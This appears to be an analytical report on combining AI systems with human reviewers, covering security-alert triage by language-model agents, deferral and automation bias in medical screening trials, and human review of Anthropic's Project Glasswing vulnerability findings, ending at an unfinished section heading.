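A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks. Its first-line analysts review alerts from detection software and either close them or escalate them for deeper investigation. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites a figure of more than 17,000 alerts a week for a typical large company, over 51% of them false positives. At 12 minutes each, 17,000 alerts would take 3,400 hours, or the full working week of nearly 100 people. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of alerts.

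The share of false alarms depends on how they are defined. A count of false positives may leave out alerts that correctly match a suspicious pattern but turn out to come from legitimate activity. A survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

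Few of the 87 core studies in the survey have evidence from working SOCs. DeepCASE (2022), which has one of the strongest results, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It reduced analysts' workload by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. A 2023 system reduced false positives by 53% on a company's logs, but the study did not follow it over time. Tao Ban, who led that study, is also an author of the survey.

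Developers' figures for their own tools need more caution. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports a sixfold improvement in the ratio of real to false alerts, based on tens of millions of alerts from customers. With that improvement, an analyst who used to read 100 false alerts for every real one would read about 17.

In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), of the security companies Sophos and Flare, describe a system that learns from analysts' past actions which alerts it can close. *CORTEX* (2025) credits AACT and similar systems with meaningful workload reductions and low rates of missed attacks. A system trained on analysts' decisions can also learn their mistakes, and comparing it with those same decisions would not reveal the mistakes.

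*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that an AI assistant shortened investigations from three hours to one and reduced false positives from 70% to 35%. These results come from a simulated SOC, where the alerts and the pressure on analysts may differ from those in a real one.

### Missed attacks after automated triage

Closing more alerts saves time but may let attacks through. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 SOC practitioners, participants said that as they delegated more work to language models, they worried less about false alarms and more about missed attacks.

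A benchmark by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, suggests the worry is justified. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from attacks. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, then their own design, AIDA. The last two rows of the table are calculations for comparison.

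| System | Attack alerts missed | Alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Five common designs | 40.4% to 70.2% | 8.5% to 14.0% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Perfect triage | 0% | 18.0% |
| Escalating every alert from two detection rules | 2.2% | 17.6% |

The five common designs sent analysts fewer alerts than there were attacks, so they could not have caught every attack. Judged by workload alone, they would still have looked better than AIDA.

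The agents often closed an alert because a search had found nothing, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. When their searches for related activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Asking the same agent to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

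In AIDA, one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides between them or asks for more evidence. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning any correct ones.

The benchmark has a serious weakness, however. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, compared with AIDA's seven, and sent no harmless alerts to analysts. Someone would have to know in advance which rules to choose, but AIDA's result is still little evidence of how well it would handle attacks that resemble ordinary activity.

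Other benchmarks give mixed results. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. It therefore closed 248 of the 794 cases, about 31%, and about one in 18 of those was a real incident. For comparison, the paper puts human analysts' detection rate at 85% to 90%, but it takes that figure from unspecified operational data. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly on one dataset and caught four of the five attacks in another. With only five attacks, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

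Attacks are also far more common in these tests than in a real SOC. AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same rate, a SOC with 17,000 alerts a week, 0.01% of them from real attacks, would send analysts about 200 false alarms and one or two real attacks each week. Reviewing these would take about 40 hours, compared with 3,400 for all 17,000 alerts, but fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated alerts would come from a real attack.

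## Does human review lower the final error rate?

Some of the errors that remain after review come from findings that the system settled without a person, and the rest come from the reviewers. Let $\kappa$ be the coverage, $r$ the selective risk and $e$ the reviewers' error rate on the findings they receive. The final error rate is

$$E = \kappa r + (1-\kappa)\,e, \qquad e = a(1-s) + (1-a)(1-c)$$

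Here $a$ is the share of escalated findings that are true, and $s$ and $c$ are the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity. Learning to defer trains a system to minimise this sum, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*.

An operator who applies the cut-offs for a perfect reviewer to the corrected scores in the batch of 1,000 reports 400 findings, 60 of them false. The operator escalates the other 600, of which 325 are true and 275 are false.

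| Review of the 600 escalated findings | False reports | True findings rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all reported | 335 | 0 | 335 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.75 | 128.75 | 32.5 | 161.25 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.9 | 87.5 | 32.5 | 120 |
| Perfect | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The reviewer with a specificity of 0.9 removes almost two-thirds of the errors, and the one with 0.75 removes about half. Even a perfect reviewer leaves 60 errors, because nobody checks the top band. Fewer errors don't always mean a lower cost. At the costs given earlier, the policy that leaves 120 errors is slightly more expensive than reporting everything.

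Review lowers errors only if reviewers are wrong less often than the system would have been on the same findings. If the system reported all 600 findings, 46% would be wrong, so even a mediocre reviewer should help. But reviewers may be less accurate on escalated findings than on ordinary ones, as in Mozannar and Sontag's photograph experiment.

### Escalated cases are harder

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to decide whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI model classified 99% of the photographs and deferred the 1% on which its score fell in a middle range. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

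Individual volunteers had earlier been right on 96.1% of a broad set of these photographs. Bondi and colleagues showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online. When shown no message about the AI, the participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Difficulty doesn't explain the whole 38-point gap. The volunteers and the participants were different people, and the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was wrong on exactly half. A comparison within the same group is more reliable. When participants couldn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Many of the photographs the model misclassified were therefore also hard for people.

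Reviewer accuracy matters more when a larger share of cases goes to people. With 1% of cases deferred, increasing the reviewers' error rate from 4% to 42% would raise the final error rate from about 2.2% to 2.6%. In the batch, where 60% of findings go to review, a reviewer who was right only 58.4% of the time would make about 250 errors. The total would be 310, only slightly below the 335 with no review.

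### The mix of true and false findings changes

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what share of the findings are true, partly because of arithmetic. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75 correctly judges about 88% of the whole batch, but only 77% of a stream in which one finding in ten is true. The operator should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately instead of relying on one accuracy figure.

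A reviewer's sensitivity and specificity can also change with the share of true cases. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Escalation usually makes true cases more common than in the original stream. For example, broken tools were several times as common in the transcripts that Mohl and colleagues' scanner flagged for them as in the full set. A reviewer who has practised on random transcripts might become more willing to accept a finding when reading flagged ones, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

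In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand studied this effect in mammography, the X-ray examination used to screen for breast cancer. They selected past examinations so that half came from women with cancer, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening. Radiologists read the images in pairs and discussed them, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The researchers also had radiologists' assessments of the same images from ordinary screening.

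This design lets researchers compare judgements of the same images when cancer is rare and when it is common. The comparison also reflects other differences, since radiologists may read differently when their verdict doesn't affect a patient. An operator could run a similar test by mixing findings that reviewers have already judged into a batch with a different share of true findings.

### The machine's verdict sways the reviewer

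Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers each judged 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without AI marks. Some of the marks were false alarms on harmless variations that resemble an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall). The table shows how often readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable.

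| Readers' experience | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The effect on inexperienced readers was large. The smaller change among moderately experienced readers could easily be chance, and with so few readers in each group, the result for the most experienced doesn't show that experience fully protects readers. Readers can also raise a suspicion rating without changing their diagnosis, so the rate of wrong diagnoses may have changed less than the ratings.

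This bias matters especially for routing because every escalated finding is a machine-generated claim. If reviewers reject 90% of false findings when they judge the evidence alone, but only 75% when they see the machine's claim, the formula should use 75%. Using 90% would leave about 41 of the batch's false reports out of the estimate.

Distrusting AI doesn't necessarily prevent the bias. Bondi and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists rated advice labelled as AI worse than advice labelled as human, although people had written all of it. Wrong advice still made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. But people don't always follow a tool's advice. They also cite a study of a child maltreatment hotline, where staff changed their decisions in response to a risk tool but recognised many of its mistakes.

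### What to tell the reviewer about a deferred case

Bondi and colleagues' main experiment tested whether the message shown with a deferred photograph affects accuracy. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions, and the researchers varied which photographs went with which message. The last two figures in the table can be calculated from the averages they report.

| Message | Participants' accuracy |
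|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 57% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants realised the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each one. The same gain on the batch's 600 escalated findings would remove 21 errors with almost no extra work.

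Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall because wrong predictions had a larger effect than correct ones. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%. Participants already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it had classified correctly, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers. They also followed the prediction more often when they were unsure of their own judgement.

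The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right half the time. If $q$ is the share of deferred cases on which the model is right, and the two effects stay the same, showing the prediction changes accuracy by

$$5.1\,q - 8.7\,(1-q) \text{ points}$$

Showing the prediction helps only when the model's accuracy, $q$, is above about 0.63. At the model's natural accuracy of 57.7% on deferred photographs, it would still do slight harm. It would help on cases where the model is right 85% of the time, but a system would usually decide those without review.

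Bondi and colleagues doubt that these exact effects will hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but two people are too few to settle the question.

An operator can't always hide the prediction, because a reviewer asked to check the claim "this code has a flaw" knows what the scanner reported. The operator can still withhold the confidence score and the scanner's argument, or ask a neutral question such as "does this function check the length of its input?" and mix in functions that the scanner did not flag.

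### Simulated referral in breast screening

The best-developed evidence on combining people and machines in this way comes from medical imaging. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and unclear cases go to a consensus meeting. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated an AI system taking over some of one radiologist's decisions.

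Leibig and colleagues' system uses two cut-offs on a score for the likelihood of cancer. It classifies examinations as normal if they score below the lower cut-off and as suspicious if they score above the upper one. Leibig and colleagues call the suspicious classification a safety net. A radiologist decides everything in between. They built the system with data from six German screening sites and set the cut-offs on separate examinations from those sites. They then tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two other sites, weighted to represent a real screening population.

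| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly settled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, set for the most automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, set for the highest sensitivity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than a radiologist, but the two combined in the main setting did better than either alone. The AI's AUROC was 0.951 on all examinations and 0.982 on those where it was confident. In a group of 10,000 women, 60 with cancer, this combination would find one or two more cancers than a single radiologist and raise about 100 fewer false alarms before the consensus meeting. The researchers chose the lower cut-off so that about 3% of cancers fell below it. If nobody checked the system's results, those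 cancers would be the missed findings in the first term of the formula.

These results come from a simulation on old records, and no radiologist used the system. Leibig and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with the decisions that radiologists had originally made on the remaining images. This assumes that radiologists would judge a referred examination as they had judged it as part of their ordinary workload. Bondi and colleagues' results make that doubtful. However, the share of cancers among the referred examinations was similar to the share in the whole population, so the prevalence effect should be small. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would accept every confident AI verdict, right or wrong.

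The only cancers in the test set were ones that screening had detected. It left out interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The sensitivities are therefore shares of the cancers that two radiologists had found together, and the study doesn't show whether the AI would find cancers that both had missed. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

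In the simulation, the other radiologist still reads every examination. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system, which would save more than the whole workload of one reader. But if both used the same AI, it would make the same mistakes for each of them, and nobody would look at the images it classified as normal for both. Leibig and colleagues say that research on this arrangement should include interval cancers.

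Google DeepMind and Google Research developed a related system, CoDoC, which learns whether to rely on an AI model's reading of an image or defer to the usual clinical process. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of UK mammograms. The rate of missed cancers matched that of double reading, and clinicians' workload fell by 66%. This analysis also used past cases, in what the company called hypothetical medical settings.

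The gains were less consistent for tuberculosis. The researchers combined CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them without changing the rate of missed cases. For the other two, no deferral rule could have produced a significant improvement.

### The MASAI trial

Trials can measure what researchers have to assume in simulations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in perceptual tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy, where randomised trials have tested AI. One of these trials, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

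In the AI group studied by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the commercial system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to call back for further tests the 1% of women with the highest risk, unless the alarm was obviously false.

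*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers.

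| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the radiologists saw the AI's output and made real decisions about patients.

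The result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is less certain. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%. The result therefore meets their standard for being no worse, but doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, though the researchers report these differences only descriptively.

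The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Detected and interval cancers total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have produced groups with about the same number of cancers, so AI-supported screening probably found some that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but measured sensitivity also rises when screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm, which leads to unnecessary treatment.

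MASAI routed examinations by risk, giving the most human attention to those most likely to show cancer, whereas Leibig and colleagues' simulated system kept the cases it was confident about and referred the unclear ones. A radiologist read every MASAI examination under the trial's standard procedure, so coverage was zero. The trial supports using a score to decide where a second reader is worth the time, but it provides no direct evidence that low-risk cases can safely go unread.

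Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10. If that also held in the trial, about one in 18 examinations with a score of 10 contained a detected cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest. Most examinations were normal even at the highest score, so a high score was a reason for closer reading, not a confident finding of cancer. The prevalence effect would be strongest for the radiologists who read the low-risk list alone, because cancers were rarest there.

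The AI group differed from the other group in several ways, including the risk scores, the marks, the number of readers and the instruction to recall the top 1%. The trial can't separate the effects of these differences. The radiologists, most of whom were experienced, read all the examinations at one hospital unit and knew which group each examination belonged to.

### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

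Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's is the most direct way to reduce automation bias. Bondi and colleagues' results support hiding the prediction altogether, since participants were right 60.2% of the time without it and 57.8% with it, averaged over the other message. The study did not test showing the prediction after a first judgement.

Medical researchers have used both approaches. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI risk score sent the examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The study found this triple reading superior to conventional reading. In MASAI, readers looked at the images before the AI's marks appeared but already knew the risk score. Leibig and colleagues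 propose showing a safety-net warning only after a radiologist has judged an examination unsuspicious.

None of these medical studies compared showing the same AI's output before and after the reviewer's first judgement, so we can't tell from them how much the order matters. An operator could measure this by randomly assigning findings to the two orders and comparing the final verdicts with outcome labels.

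Recording the reviewer's judgement both before and after they see the scanner's argument also shows whether the argument helps. Suppose reviewers change 50 verdicts after seeing it, and outcome labels show that 20 changes corrected an error while 30 introduced one. Showing the argument has then led to ten more errors overall, and the operator should stop showing it. A first judgement made without the score is also easier to combine with the score mathematically, because combining the score with a judgement that already takes it into account counts the same evidence twice.

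### Known cases in the queue

An operator can also add findings with known outcomes to the review queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. The operator can then use each reviewer's decisions on these findings to estimate that reviewer's sensitivity and specificity under working conditions.

Easy seeded findings may not reveal a serious decline in reviewers' accuracy. Mou and colleagues analysed CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small photographs, collected with attention checks. Nine annotators passed the checks although their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Seeded findings should therefore be about as difficult as the escalated ones. A good source is past escalated findings that a second expert or a reproducible test has settled.

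The number of cases needed depends on how large a drop in performance the operator wants to detect. Suppose a reviewer should reject 90% of false findings, and the operator wants to notice if that falls to 75%. With 40 seeded false findings, the operator could raise an alarm if the reviewer accepts eight or more. This rule would catch the drop 82% of the time and give a false alarm 4% of the time. At 12 minutes each, the 40 reviews take eight hours per reviewer. Measuring sensitivity requires a similar number of true findings.

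Seeding measures errors but doesn't correct them unless the operator acts on the results, for example by retraining a reviewer or adding a second one. It may also change how reviewers behave. Adding true findings to a queue where they are very rare could counteract the prevalence effect, but adding too many would make the queue unlike the real stream.

### Second readers

Double reading is the usual safeguard in mammography. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In a group the size of MASAI's AI group, double reading would find about 23 more cancers and require roughly 53,000 extra readings.

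A second reader's effect on errors depends on which findings they check and how the operator combines the verdicts. The table again uses the 600 escalated findings, with every reviewer assumed to have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and to make independent mistakes. Its counts of false reports include the 60 from the unreviewed top band.

| Use of a second reader | False reports | True findings rejected | Total errors | Reviews |
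|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 32.5 | 120 | 600 |
| Checks what the first rejected | 112.25 | 3.25 | 115.5 | 880 |
| Checks what the first accepted | 62.75 | 61.75 | 124.5 | 920 |
| Checks everything, and a third settles disagreements | 67.7 | 9.1 | 76.8 | 1,308 |

Checking only one kind of verdict hardly changes the total number of errors. It reduces one kind of error but increases the other, which is still worthwhile if their costs differ. With the costs given earlier, having a second person check the rejected findings lowers the total cost from 1,687.5 to about 1,506. Checking every verdict removes far more errors but takes more than twice as many reviews as using a single reader.

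Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, especially if the second can see the first one's verdict, as was normal in both groups of MASAI. If the second reviewer confirmed half of the first one's wrong rejections instead of a tenth, 16.25 true findings would be lost instead of 3.25. Hiding the first verdict adds no reading time and should make the mistakes more independent, but disagreements then need a third opinion.

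### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

A single estimate of a reviewer's accuracy can also become wrong within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, where specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The same drop across all 600 escalated findings in the batch would add about 30 false reports.

Their method adjusts deferral to such changes and has two versions. The simpler one learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a session, such as the tenth or fortieth case. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, and also uses whether the person's most recent checked answer was right. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' fatigue method, neither version assumes a particular curve for the decline.

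Mou and colleagues tested the method on photographs, using simulated reviewers who followed the accuracy curves of three real CIFAR-10H annotators. The table gives the combined accuracy of the reviewer and the model.

| Annotator | Standard learning to defer | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
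| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came from learning when in a session each person tends to make mistakes. Feedback on recent answers added less than half a point, but it added as much as 0.58 points, for annotator 454, when the simulated reviewer's accuracy fell at an unexpected time. An operator might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple record of accuracy by time of day, and could schedule the hardest findings for the hours when reviewers are most accurate.

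When the researchers replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones, the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person. In a test with chest X-rays, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to about 0.837, but the reviewer was simulated and the researchers exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare. They have not tested the method with working clinicians or moderators.

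The system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on cases it deferred to them and somebody later verified. If it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it gets no data to show when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case solely to gather feedback, and seeded cases could also provide it. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use these accuracy records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions.

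## What happened when AI-found software flaws were sent to human triage?

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public. The aim was to find and fix software flaws before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. It publishes running totals of what happens to the open-source findings, so outsiders can see how human review copes with a very large number of them.

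### The path of a finding

A finding starts as a candidate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is real and assesses its severity. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reviewer then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainer who receives the report decides whether to write a patch and publish a security advisory.

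Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this independent check. In May, it did so only when maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings (Anthropic, 2026), but the November description omits that condition. The table compares the totals on Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
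| Confirmed by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Sent directly to maintainers | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November totals include findings from other Claude models, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. Anthropic warns that the direct reports "may contain false positives". It calls all the reported findings "disclosed", meaning reported to maintainers rather than made public (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

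Between the two dates, the firms reviewed 4,476 candidates while the models produced 14,947 new ones, so the number that no firm had reviewed rose from 21,119 to 31,590. At that rate of review, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing new.

A second backlog formed after the review. The number of findings that the firms had confirmed but Anthropic had not reported through this route grew from 1,259 in May to 4,147 by November. Some of these flaws were already known and needed no report, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. Someone else may find these flaws before Anthropic reports them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

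Maintainers are also short of time, so faster reporting would not remove the bottleneck. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

### What the 94.2% covers

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones. By May, Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 (28%) of those. They had checked only about 150 (less than 1%) of the 16,817 rated medium or low.

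This is verification bias, and its size is unknown. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a warning from Echo, a software supply-chain company, that the confirmation rate may describe only the best candidates. Reviewers confirmed about 94% of the few lower-rated findings they checked, an equally high rate, but those findings are too few, and probably too carefully chosen, to represent the rest. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that outsiders could not judge the model without the false-alarm rate of its unfiltered output, which the dashboard still doesn't provide.

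Anthropic also defines a true finding broadly, including flaws that someone had already reported and "won't fix" cases, in which the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to address it. For example, the affected code may be hard to reach, or the project may not try to prevent that kind of attack. Anthropic counts these cases because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer does. It acknowledges that the firms can be wrong, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

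If none of the earlier verdicts changed, the firms confirmed 95.7% of the findings they reviewed after May. The rise from 90.8% could be due to better models or to a change in which findings were chosen for review.

### Severity ratings

Claude's severity ratings help decide which findings people check first. Across 1,868 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, Claude's rating exactly matched the firm's 88% of the time. Most of these matches were findings that both had rated high. The firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

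The sample probably makes Claude's ratings look better than they are. The ledger includes only findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and findings a firm has downgraded are less likely to be included. In May, reviewers kept 69% of the valid findings Claude had rated high or critical within those two categories, compared with 96% in the ledger.

Maintainers lowered the ratings further. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Help Net Security describes a case in which Claude rated a flaw in Temporal, a workflow management server, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. A model given only the source code can't easily determine how people deploy the software.

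### curl's 45 reports

On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at the maintainers' request and leaves the triage to them. Anthropic said it launched the service because it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, had manually reviewed about 6,000, and didn't have enough people to validate the rest (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). By 2 November, there were almost 9,000 more candidates and only a few hundred more reviews.

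The program curl, which is widely used for transferring data over the internet, was one of the projects that enrolled. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes an automated email that arrived on 5 November with 45 reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium and 44 as low. The maintainers assessed all of them.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
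|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report in the last row had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an earlier count, covering 34 of the reports. At that point the maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and left nine undecided. The final count has only five confirmed, so they must have reversed at least one confirmation.

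Only 11% of the 45 reports correctly identified a vulnerability in curl, but 91% identified a real problem in the code. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026. The project had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, which accounts for some of the difference.

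This result is compatible with the firms' 94.2%. The firms had mostly reviewed findings that Claude rated high or critical, and their definition of a true finding would include some of curl's 36 ordinary bugs. Curl's code is also unusually well tested, so few serious flaws may remain. In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) had described a first scan of 178,000 lines of the code. According to Garrity's summary, one of the scan's five findings was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false.

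An outside firm can reproduce a crash and remove false claims before they reach a volunteer maintainer, but only the project can decide what it treats as a vulnerability. Maintainers can do both, but then they have to read everything a firm would have removed. curl's maintainers had to work through 45 long reports to find five minor vulnerabilities, and they usually had to write the fixes themselves. They had volunteered for this and want to know about bugs, but Stenberg says the project may reconsider if the findings remain so trivial.

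Sending findings directly, without outside review, probably suits organisations with paid security staff better than it suits open-source maintainers. Anthropic reports that companies used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Yet by November, 63% of the reports to open-source maintainers had also gone out without outside review.

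### What the unreviewed candidates could contain

The number of real flaws among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates depends heavily on what one assumes about them:

| Assumption | Share that would count | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Firms would confirm them as often as the reviewed ones | 94.2% | 29,800 true findings |
| Maintainers would accept them as vulnerabilities as often as curl did | 11.1% | 3,500 vulnerabilities |

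Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from how they define what to count. Of curl's 45 reports, 41 were real bugs. If the second estimate counted every real bug at that rate, it would rise to about 28,800, close to the first.

Neither assumption is safe, because the first extends a rate from mostly serious findings to mostly minor ones, and the second relies on a single well-tested project. Duplicates would also lower both estimates. About 23% of the entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates, and if the same is true of the unreviewed candidates, the first estimate would fall to about 23,000 distinct flaws.

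Anthropic could replace these guesses with an audit sample. If the firms checked a random 400 of the unreviewed candidates, they could estimate the share of true ones to within about five percentage points. The check would take about two weeks at their average pace since May. The maintainers' verdicts on the same 400 would also show how many count as vulnerabilities.

### VulnCheck's criticism and Anthropic's reasons

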